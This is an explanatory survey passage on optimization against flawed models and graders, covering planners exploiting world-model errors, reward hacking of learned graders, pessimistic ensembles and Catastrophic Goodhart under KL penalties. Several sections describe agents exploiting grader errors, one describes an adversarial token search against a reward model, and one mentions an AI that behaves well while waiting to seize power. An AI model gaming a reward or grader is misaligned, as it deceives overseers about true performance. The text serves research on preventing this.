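A planner can find a good plan and then lose it within a single search. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) showed this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* with simulated robots that plan towards an image of a goal. The planner searches in rounds, like the one Jia and colleagues studied, and draws each new set of 300 candidate plans around the best 30 from the previous round. After every round, Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan from the same starting position.

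In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. Its plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even as the model predicted that they were getting closer to the goal. By round 30, the planner had found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its plan at that round failed on 64 of them.

Tian and colleagues traced most of these failures to a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show only one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose movements that were too large. When they corrected the positions and retrained the model, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82%. The usual check on a model's accuracy had not revealed the mistake.

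The search also relied more on the model's errors as it went on. After ten rounds, an average of 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real. After 20 rounds, only 44% was, so the planner was choosing mainly by the model's errors. The planner could not have used the model's own score to detect the problem, because given one plan that worked and one that failed, the score distinguished them only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

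In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the search ended in failure on 14% to 68% of the problems it had solved at some earlier point. In the other six, it did so on at most 8%. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tested a different search method in a simulated maze, with up to 90 rounds of improvement from each of 720 saved positions. It also found that extra optimization mainly improved the predicted score.

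A longer search sometimes helps a planner. To find out when, Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and scored that solution with the planner's own model. If the solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search missed it, and more search may help. If a failed plan scores at least as well, the model is scoring plans wrongly, and more search will probably not help. Most failures on PushT, where a robot pushes a block into position, came from missed solutions, while most failures on Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, came from wrong scores. Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger.

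| Tasks and model | Solved with the standard search | Solved with four times the search |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 |

The gain in the last row could easily be chance. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of the 112 tasks, but better predictions had almost no connection with better results. Jia and colleagues also ran PushT with less accurate versions of the same model, keeping the tasks and planner the same. The share of failures due to misjudged plans rose from 22% to 80% and eventually to 100%.

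*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) also found that a wider search raised success with the same learned score. On PushT, a planner that searched once through 9,000 candidates succeeded in 67% of episodes. Another planner, which replanned as it went using several smaller searches with 1,920 candidates in total, succeeded in 36%. In a maze task, the planner that replanned did better, with 90% against 77%. Replanning lets an agent notice a bad prediction and recover, as long as the first mistake hasn't made recovery impossible.

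### Accurate predictions with a learned grader

Bakshi and Bose gave their planner a perfect simulator, so any mistake had to come from the grader that scored its plans. At each step, the planner started from a policy that imitated demonstrations, drew 256 variations on its plan and averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The weights were fairly even in a gentle search, while nearly all the weight went to the top plan in a hard search. The graders learned from pairs of clips that people or a simulated teacher had compared.

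| Task and source of the comparisons | Imitation alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, 300 by a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 500 simulated | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Run (HalfCheetah), 2,000 by a crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |

Hard search beat imitation in every row when it used the true score, but always did worse when it used a learned score. The worst result came from a grader trained on one person's comparisons. Hard search with this grader failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the imitating policy opened it every time. Yet this grader was the most accurate on new pairs of clips, choosing the better clip 97% of the time.

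Bakshi and Bose suspect the problem came from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. A planner compares many similar plans, so it needs the grader to judge close pairs correctly, and the person's labels gave no information about those. Another grader was 88% accurate on ordinary pairs but nearly useless to a search, because its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value.

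*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for three patterns in true performance besides a rise followed by a fall: it may keep rising, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, the running robot's performance rose and then fell, performance on the drawer and plate tasks fell from the start with 500 labels, and performance on a window-opening task rose throughout. With 2,000 simulated comparisons, hard search became safe for the drawer task but not for the plate task.

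An average can also hide harm in particular tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 movements at a time and used a simulator to choose between them. They deliberately put errors into the simulator, such as misplacing objects by about ten centimetres. Across 60 cases, going from one proposed movement to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulator would have raised it to 49.8%, so the faulty one provided about half that improvement.

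In some tasks, however, considering more candidates made the results much worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this task because it showed the effect, and they ran it only ten times at each setting. Their count of individual decisions is stronger evidence. They tested a rule that rejects every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe. With misplaced objects, increasing the number of candidates from five to 75 raised the number of unsafe movements that got past the rule from 95 to 161, because the additional search found more movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe.

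### Several models and a pessimistic estimate

The simplest precaution is to stop the search early. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using half of a set of test problems to choose a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to check it. But stopping early only avoids the later losses, so in Tian and colleagues' door task it could at best keep the 56% success rate the planner reached after 11 rounds.

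The usual technical remedy changes the score instead:

1. Train several models or graders on the same data, each from a different random starting point.
2. Score every candidate plan with all of them.
3. Take the average score and subtract a penalty for disagreement, such as one standard deviation of the scores.
4. Choose the plan with the highest remaining score.

This produces a *pessimistic* value estimate. The models' predictions should be similar for plans like those in their data and differ for unfamiliar ones, so the penalty mostly affects plans whose scores are unreliable.

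In the running example, an agent with one model overrates about 250 of its 10,000 long shots enough to prefer them to the ordinary plan, which is worth 90 units. The table shows the results of using five models instead, each with errors of the same size. Because the errors multiply the true value, the agent takes averages and standard deviations of the logarithms of the estimates.

| Share of the error variance common to all five models | Long shots that beat 90 on average score | Long shots that beat 90 after the penalty |
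|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | practically 0 |
| Half | 58 | 6 |
| All | 250 | 250 |

If the models' errors are independent, averaging is almost enough by itself. If the models share half the variance of their errors, the penalty for disagreement removes nine-tenths of the remaining overrated plans, but the agent still chooses one of the six that are left. A mistake that all the models share causes no disagreement, so the penalty does not correct it.

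Models that learn from the same data share mistakes. According to Bakshi and Bose, disagreement among their five graders understated the real error by a factor of up to 2.8. The penalty raised the result of hard search on the drawer task from 504 to 801 with 500 simulated comparisons, but only from 216 to 261 with the person's comparisons. It did not help on the plate task.

Tian and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty with five models and raised success on the door task from 39% to 61%. Another check raised it to 76%. In this check, a small network infers the agent's movement from two successive predicted positions, and the plan loses points if that movement doesn't match the planned one. The check needs no retraining and adds at most 3.1% to the planning time. It brought no clear benefit where the planner already worked well, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%.

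For language models, Yu and colleagues measure how unusual an answer is, instead of comparing several graders. They train a second network to reproduce the grader's internal representation of typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtract its error on each answer from that answer's score. With 512 candidates, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. But on BigBench-Hard, ignoring the grader's scores and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so using the scores lowered accuracy there.

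Bakshi and Bose also proved how much a planner can be sure of gaining when it knows only the typical size of the grader's errors. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates, and suppose the planner divides its choice equally among the best *k* of *N* plans. Compared with an average candidate:

guaranteed gain = estimated gain − *σ* √(*N*/*k* − 1)

Suppose the scores of 10,000 plans follow a normal distribution. The best one typically scores 3.86 standard deviations above the average, but the square root for a single plan is about 100. The planner can therefore be sure of a gain only if the errors are less than 4% as large as the spread of the scores. If it chose at random among the best 1,000, the estimated gain would fall to 1.75 standard deviations, but the square root would fall to 3, so the errors could be up to 58% as large as the spread. The worst case for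 the single plan, in which nearly all the error falls on that plan, is unlikely if errors are random but quite possible if the search selects for them.

Bakshi and Bose used the true score to rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and checked how often the grader's rankings matched. The planner then searched only as hard as that agreement justified. It kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's result on the drawer and plate tasks, and with the person's comparisons it did not search at all. On the window task, however, searching harder would have done better.

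New data helped most. When half of the 500 comparisons for the drawer came from the planner's own attempts, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised the score to 975. New data would help much less against long shots, because a few failed attempts provide almost no information about a tiny probability.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, took pessimism further with an idealised agent similar to AIXI. The agent keeps only its most probable hypotheses about the world, just enough to cover a fixed share *β* of its belief, such as 95%. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses and follows the policy with the highest score.

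Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. The agent is more likely to ask for help when it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own worst-case estimate. It always asks if that estimate is zero for every policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often.

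Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, consider a hypothesis that matches the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this hypothesis, because the two differ only after the event. If *β* is high enough for the agent to keep it, every policy that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Writing *w* for the hypothesis's initial probability:

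probability that the agent ever causes the event on its own ≤ (1 − *β*)/*w*

If *w* is one in 100,000, limiting the risk to 1% requires a *β* of 99.99999%. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But the event has to be simple enough for the agent's hypotheses to detect, and the true world has to be among those hypotheses.

The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the first cure to its mentor. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more often than the mentor does. But nobody can run the agent with a realistic range of hypotheses, because the calculation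 is far too large.

Pessimism of this kind protects against only some long shots. Suppose a scheme succeeds only if a one-in-a-million hypothesis about the world is true. The scheme is worthless under more probable hypotheses, so its worst-case value is low and the agent rejects it. But suppose every hypothesis gives a lottery ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The worst-case expected value then equals the ordinary one, and a large enough prize would justify buying the ticket. Cohen and Hutter rule out such a lottery by limiting rewards to between 0 and 1.

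### Whether language models accept long shots

The planners in these experiments chose plans that their models or graders overrated, but none gave up a sure gain for a tiny chance of an enormous one. In many of the tests, a plan could only succeed or fail. If every success is worth the same, the plan with the highest expected utility is the one most likely to succeed, so an agent with correct estimates would never choose a long shot. The experiments therefore support the claim that search selects overrated plans, but they cannot show whether an agent would accept a long shot it had valued correctly.

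Researchers could give language models that choice directly, by describing any gamble in words. Tests with tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs seem rare, if they exist at all. The closest is *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which offered models a series of choices between a gamble and a sure option.

| Model | Took the gamble when its expected value was higher | Took the gamble when its expected value was lower |
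|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% |

Most of the models followed expected value closely. When the two options had the same expected value, all but GPT-4o mini usually took the sure one. But the gambles appear to have had even odds, so we can't tell from the results what the models would do with a one-in-a-billion chance. The other tests also use ordinary stakes. The prizes in the prompts of *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) are at most $100, and in those of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) a treasure is behind one of four doors.

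A model that follows expected value at even odds might also do so at extreme odds, or it might reject such bets as absurd. Researchers could test this by stating the probability and payoff outright. To test whether a model's own reasoning leads it to choose long shots, they would have to let it generate plans and estimate their chances of success, then check whether it chooses long shots more often as it considers more plans.

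## A rare extreme action under a penalty for unusual behaviour

Many of the overrated plans in these experiments were unlike anything in the models' training data. One response is to penalise the agent for unusual behaviour, as chatbot developers often do when they train a language model to earn high scores from a learned grader. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the usual penalty can fail completely. With some kinds of error in the grader, an agent can raise its average score arbitrarily high while behaving almost exactly as before, because it needs to take an extreme action only rarely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

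### How the penalty works

The agent starts from a *base policy*, which gives each possible action a probability. For a chatbot, an action is a whole answer, and the base policy is the language model before this stage of training. A grader gives each action a score *U*, which is the sum of the action's true value *V* and an error *X*. Training looks for a new policy that maximizes:

average *U* − *β* × (KL divergence from the base policy)

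The number *β* is the price of each nat of divergence. Writing *P*(*a*) for the probability of an action under the new policy and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the base policy:

KL divergence = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*))

There are good reasons to expect this penalty to prevent extreme actions. If the base policy never takes some action, a new policy that sometimes takes it has infinite divergence from the base policy. The grader was also trained on answers much like the base policy's, so its errors should be small while the new policy stays close to it. The chatbots that Gao and colleagues trained improved at low divergence and got worse only at higher divergence.

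The KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and weights it by how often the new policy takes the action. If training makes an action 100 million times more likely, the logarithm is only 18.4. If the new policy still takes that action just once in 10,000 times, the action adds 0.0018 nats to the divergence. The average score gives the action the same small weight, but it uses the score itself, not its logarithm. So each time the agent takes the extreme action, it is penalised for about 18 nats and receives the whole score. Whether the score outweighs the penalty depends on how quickly high scores become rare.

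### Heavy tails make extremes cheap

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Log-normal distributions and power laws such as *t*<sup>−2</sup> have heavy tails. Normal distributions have light tails, and bounded distributions have no tail beyond their limit.

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, however high the target and however small the divergence allowed, some other distribution has a mean above the target and a divergence from the original below the limit. The proof picks a high threshold *t* and raises the probability of exceeding it to *c*/*t*, keeping the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold unchanged. This adds at least about *c* to the mean, since every score beyond the threshold exceeds *t*. As *t* increases, the divergence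 falls to zero.

Suppose the chance of a score above *t* under the base policy is *t*<sup>−2</sup> for any *t* above 1. Scores above one million then have a chance of 10<sup>−12</sup>. Raising that chance to 10<sup>−4</sup> adds about 200 to the average score, because scores above one million average two million. The penalty is 10<sup>−4</sup> × ln(10<sup>8</sup>), minus a small amount because all other scores become slightly rarer, or about 0.0017 nats. With a higher threshold, the same gain incurs an even smaller penalty.

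| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it before | Chance after | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 0.13 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.0017 |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>−16</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.00002 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>−24</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.000000003 |

This cannot happen when the quantity is light-tailed. By Theorem 2, a limit on the divergence also limits how far the mean of such a quantity can move, and that limit approaches zero as the divergence does. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their mean by *m* requires a divergence of at least *m*<sup>2</sup>/2 nats. The 0.0017 nats from the example would allow an increase of at most about 0.06, and an increase of 100 would require at least 5,000 nats.

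Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which choose one word or part of a word at a time, provided that the score depends only on the finished text. Together with Theorem 2, it gives the paper's main conclusion. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one, some policies have an enormous average score but almost no divergence from the base policy, and their true value is practically the same.

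Theorem 4 covers the hopeful case, in which the error *X* and the true value *V* are independent and both have light tails. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each action's base probability by e<sup>*U*/*β*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because *U* = *X* + *V*, this factor is the product of e<sup>*X*/*β*</sup> and e<sup>*V*/*β*</sup>, so the agent favours true value as strongly as it favours error. If *V* is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its average rises by 1/*β*. When *V* has no upper limit, a weak enough penalty can therefore raise the average true value above any given level.

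### A rare action is not a long shot

The policy in the worked example resembles a long shot, since nearly all its extra score comes from an action it takes once in 10,000 times. But an agent that chooses a long shot definitely carries out the plan, which then probably fails. Here the agent chooses its action at random, and if it chooses the extreme action, it is certain to get the enormous score. That score is almost entirely error, so the action's real value is much smaller. The two problems can also occur together, if the extreme action is itself a long shot whose chance of success the grader has overestimated.

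Such a policy is hard to recognise from its behaviour. Somebody who watches 1,000 of its actions has a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The companion post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* originally said it was impossible to tell the policy from the base policy by observation. The post changed this to "difficult" after a commenter objected that training would have to include some of the extreme actions, whose scores would stand out. It also distinguishes the policy from an AI that behaves well while it waits for a chance to seize power, because the policy takes the extreme action at random and needs no understanding of its situation.

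The penalty has a different effect when the number of actions is finite, as in the example with 10,000 long shots. Suppose the base policy takes the ordinary plan 99% of the time and otherwise picks a long shot at random, so each long shot has a one in a million chance of being picked. The agent values the ordinary plan at 90 units and the best-looking long shot at 7,000, although that long shot is really worth 1. The table shows the best policy at several penalty strengths.

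| Price per nat (*β*) | Chance of taking the best-looking long shot |
|---|---|
| 2,000 units | 0.003% |
| 1,000 units | 0.1% |
| 500 units | 50% |
| 400 units | 97% |

A large enough penalty protects the agent, but to set it the designer has to know roughly how large the worst overestimate will be. With 100,000 long shots instead of 10,000, the best-looking one would have an estimated value of about 25,000 units, and with the penalty set at 1,000 the agent would take it more than 99.9% of the time. Because the agent's estimates are log-normal and so have a heavy tail, the overestimates in a longer list can outweigh any fixed penalty, until the estimated probabilities reach 1.

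The rare action returns if the designer limits the total divergence instead of penalising it at a fixed rate. With a limit of 0.01 nats and the original 10,000 long shots, the agent would take the best-looking one about once in 650 choices. Developers sometimes adjust *β* during training to hold the divergence near a target, which has much the same effect as a limit. Kwa and colleagues expect a policy trained this way to end up with little true value. They imagine an agent that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the grader, and how extreme its exploits are. Once the exploits account for most of the average score, the agent loses little score by letting quality fall and using the divergence this frees for more extreme exploits.

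### Accepting anything above a high score

The result does not depend entirely on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities, among all actions that score above a threshold. Their Theorem 5 states that as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted actions returns to what it was without selection, provided that the error and the true value are independent, the error has a heavy tail of a well-behaved kind, and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter.

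Suppose the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of an error above *t* is *t*<sup>−2</sup>, and the threshold is 100. An error reaches 100 by itself about once in 10,000 times, while a true value that high is practically impossible. Nearly every accepted action therefore has a huge error and an ordinary true value. If the error were also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the most likely way to reach 100 would be for the error and the true value to contribute about 50 each, so the agent would gain a great deal. By Theorem 6, when the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of accepted actions grows without limit as the threshold rises.

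Kwa and colleagues tested these predictions with artificial numbers, taking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates. With normally distributed errors, the true value kept rising as they added candidates. With moderately heavy tails, it usually rose at first, then fell after about 100 to 1,000 candidates. With an extremely heavy tail, it never rose significantly.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post in the series that became the paper, pointed out that a smile normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of lifeless objects with smiling faces. An agent that pushes a measure to extremes may leave the conditions under which the measure worked, and the measure's errors then no longer resemble random noise.

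Even light-tailed errors can be harmful if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The grader scores the best actions accurately, yet almost every action that scores above a high threshold is a mediocre one with a large error. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the actions above the threshold falls to 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because actions near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to pass. The dependence is still harmful, since independent errors of the same size would have let the average true value rise without limit.

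El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separately proved that the tail of the error distribution determines whether hard optimization helps, does nothing or does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true value and showed that the outcome can then be much worse. In their example, large errors tend to accompany low true values. With an error tail like *t*<sup>−2</sup>, accepting only scores above 100 would cut the average true value from 1 to about 0.0001, close to its minimum of zero.

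This also answers a reader who objected that the word "catastrophic" was misleading, because optimization has done no harm if the result is merely no better than the base policy. The authors replied that they meant it as in "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing a skill it had learned. They added that results can fall below the starting point only if error and true value are not independent.

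### Measuring the tails of real graders

Kwa and colleagues examined whether real graders have heavy tails, using two that score language models' answers. One is based on the language model Pythia and has 1.4 billion parameters. The other, called Starling, has 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the words and word fragments that language models use. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2.

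The Pythia-based grader's scores for random sequences were close to normal, as were Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The chatbot's texts are the more relevant test, because a sensible base policy does not produce random tokens. But a sample of 16,000 gives little evidence about scores much rarer than one in 16,000, and the example above depended on scores with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

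They therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly, using a method developed for attacks on language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama 2 would produce it with a probability of about 10<sup>−582</sup>. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, which does not match its own figures.) With about the same divergence, a policy could raise the score far more by favouring the chatbot's better answers. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10<sup>2,000</sup> possible sequences, so it does not rule out much higher scores elsewhere.

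Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that public graders' scores often appear to have light tails on ordinary prompts. They then trained a model to search for token sequences that exploit a newer grader. Under a KL penalty, that grader's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, while the scores a second grader gave the answers first rose and then fell. A grader's scores may therefore look harmless until an agent learns where the grader's flaws are.

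Kwa and colleagues also showed the failure in training, but only after deliberately making a grader's score flawed by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They trained a small language model on this score with a KL penalty. The score passed a billion, and the model's answers filled with "the".

Heavy tails do not explain every case in which a chatbot gets worse as its score rises. Gao and colleagues observed this decline even though the graders in the measurements seem to have light tails and, by Theorem 4, light-tailed, independent errors should not cause it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value depend on each other. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training with imperfect graders has worked as well as it has.

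### Penalties that count rare departures

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose replacing KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio *P*/*Q*, with chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the worked example, the extreme actions become 100 million times more likely and occur once in 10,000 times, so the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.0017. With chi-squared divergence, moving the threshold outwards no longer reduces the policy's penalty.

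Their guarantee applies when scores and true values have a correlation of *r* under the base policy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations and writing *χ*<sup>2</sup> for the divergence:

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) *χ*<sup>2</sup>)) / *r*

With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, a score gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63. The guarantee needs finite standard deviations, so it also fails when the tails are very heavy. If the chance of a score above *t* were *t*<sup>−1.5</sup>, the same increase of about 200 in the average would require a divergence of about 4.4 at a threshold of one million and 0.0044 at a trillion.

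Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses. Slightly smaller insulin doses, for example, can gradually take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true results of some of their tests, where higher is better.

| Penalty | Chatbot | Blood sugar control (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
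| None | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| KL on situations and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Base policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |

For blood sugar, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing unusual situations, and using chi-squared added little. The chatbot's advantage under chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs with KL. These tests therefore support penalizing unusual situations more clearly than they support switching from KL to chi-squared.

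In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train an agent for the least favourable true goal that has a given correlation with the score, and report better worst-case results than with the chi-squared penalty. Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and a close relative of chi-squared. They prove that some of these limit the gain in score for many heavy tails, though not for power laws such as *t*<sup>−2</sup>. When they made a grader's scores artificially heavy-tailed, the answers' ratings from a stronger grader rose and then collapsed under KL, but levelled off under the other penalties.

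A stricter penalty also makes it harder to learn anything new. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that a chi-squared limit is probably useful only if the base policy is already capable, because the new policy cannot make any outcome vastly more likely. The same is true of directly capping how much an action's probability can be multiplied, as a quantilizer does.

### Bounded scores and other ways out

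Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find the policies they describe. These policies are one of many kinds that score highly, and when the penalty per nat of divergence is fixed and scores have no limit, there is no best policy. They think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case the true value might grow too.

Bounding every score prevents the effect, much as bounding utility makes the sums in de Blanc's theorem converge. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training language models to reason, gives a correct answer 1 point and any other answer −1, and uses no KL penalty. With these scores, an action taken once in 10,000 times can change the average by at most 0.0002. Limiting only the average would not help, because an agent that gains nothing from an average above 100 could still reach 100 through rare extreme actions.

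*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", since it limits how far an agent can follow a bad score but does not correct the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the grader to give cautious scores. In its tests, a language model trained on these scores needed no KL penalty.

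Bounding the reward has a drawback when the true value has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where a few very large gains and losses can determine the overall result. If its designers cut every reward to a fixed range, the agent has no more reason to avoid a loss that ruins its owner than one at the edge of that range.

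## An agent that ignores chances below a fixed floor

An agent with a *probability floor* chooses a threshold, treats any outcome less likely than that as impossible, and maximizes expected utility over the remaining outcomes. Like a bound on payoffs, the floor limits how much a rare outcome can add to a plan's value. Bostrom's mugger could not persuade an agent whose floor was one in 100,000, because the agent would treat Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion chance of being paid as zero, however much the mugger promised.

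Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the rule in 1714 to put a sensible price on the St. Petersburg game. He wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. According to Kosonen, the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore very small probabilities but doesn't have to. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argued that agents should ignore them, because people who maximize expected utility can "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". Monton admitted to having no complete theory yet, and it is hard to say exactly what the agent should ignore.

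### Which outcomes to drop

In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent drops every outcome whose probability is below the floor and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. It then values a free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars the same as no ticket, though the ticket can only help. If the agent used the dropped outcomes to break ties, it would take the ticket. But it could still prefer a plan that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse, as in Kosonen's example with a floor of 3% and a number drawn at random from 1 to 100.

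| Number drawn | Plan A pays | Plan B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | nothing | nothing |

Plan B pays the same as plan A on every number except 50, where it pays $90 more. The agent ignores the $100 outcome in both plans because its chance is only 1% under plan A and 2% under plan B. Among the remaining outcomes, plan A has 50 chances in 99 of paying $10, worth $5.05 on average, and plan B has 49 in 98, worth $5.00, so the agent picks plan A.

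Suppose the agent instead ignores improbable states of the world, here the numbers 50 and 51. The two plans then tie, and the tie-break correctly favours plan B. However, what counts as a state depends on which plans the agent is comparing. Suppose the floor is 2%. Plan C pays $1,000 on the numbers 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise, plan D always pays $10, and plan E pays $1,000 on the number 1 and $1 otherwise. The agent prefers C to D, because a 2% chance counts. It prefers D to E, because it ignores E's 1% chance of $1,000. But it also prefers E to C. In that comparison the numbers 1 and 2 have different results, so they are separate states with a 1% chance each, and the agent ignores both.

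Comparing all the plans at once removes the circle, but then the choice between C and D depends on whether E is on the list. A search would make this much worse. If seventeen plans each depend on a separate coin toss, the world has 131,072 equally likely possible states, each with a probability below a floor of one in 100,000.

Two versions avoid these faults by using the chance of doing at least this well, or at least this badly, in place of the chance of one exact result. Beckstead and Thomas describe *tail discounting*, in which the agent lines up a plan's outcomes from worst to best and cuts a slice of probability equal to the floor off each end. In *stochastic discounting*, which Kosonen sets out, the agent treats an extreme payoff as if it were only as large as the best payoff the plan has a non-negligible chance of reaching. For positive payoffs *u*<sub>1</sub> < *u*<sub>2</sub> <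 … the value of a plan is:

value = *u*<sub>1</sub> P(at least *u*<sub>1</sub>) + (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) P(at least *u*<sub>2</sub>) + …

The agent stops adding when the next probability falls below the floor. In the first example, the chance of at least $100 is below 3% under both plans, so each plan is worth 0.51 × $10 = $5.10, and the agent chooses plan B on the tie-break.

### Dividing one outcome into many

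Pruss (2022) gives a case in which the simple rule discards every outcome. A game picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large limit and pays that many dollars. If the limit is 999,998, each of the million possible payments has a one-in-a-million chance. The average payment is about $500,000, but an agent with a floor of one in 100,000 would ignore every payment and have nothing left to evaluate.

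Ordinary outcomes raise the same problem if described finely enough. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether a 50% chance of ten happy years is one outcome or many, since those years could go in countless slightly different ways. Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This rule helps when the agent is indifferent to the details, but in Pruss's game every payment has a different value.

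The agent might drop outcomes only until the total probability of the dropped outcomes reaches the floor. Pruss points out that this doesn't settle which ones to drop, and starting from the lowest payments gives a different answer from starting from the highest. Tail discounting does settle it, because the agent removes the ten lowest and ten highest payments. The average of the rest is still about $500,000.

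### Small risks that add up

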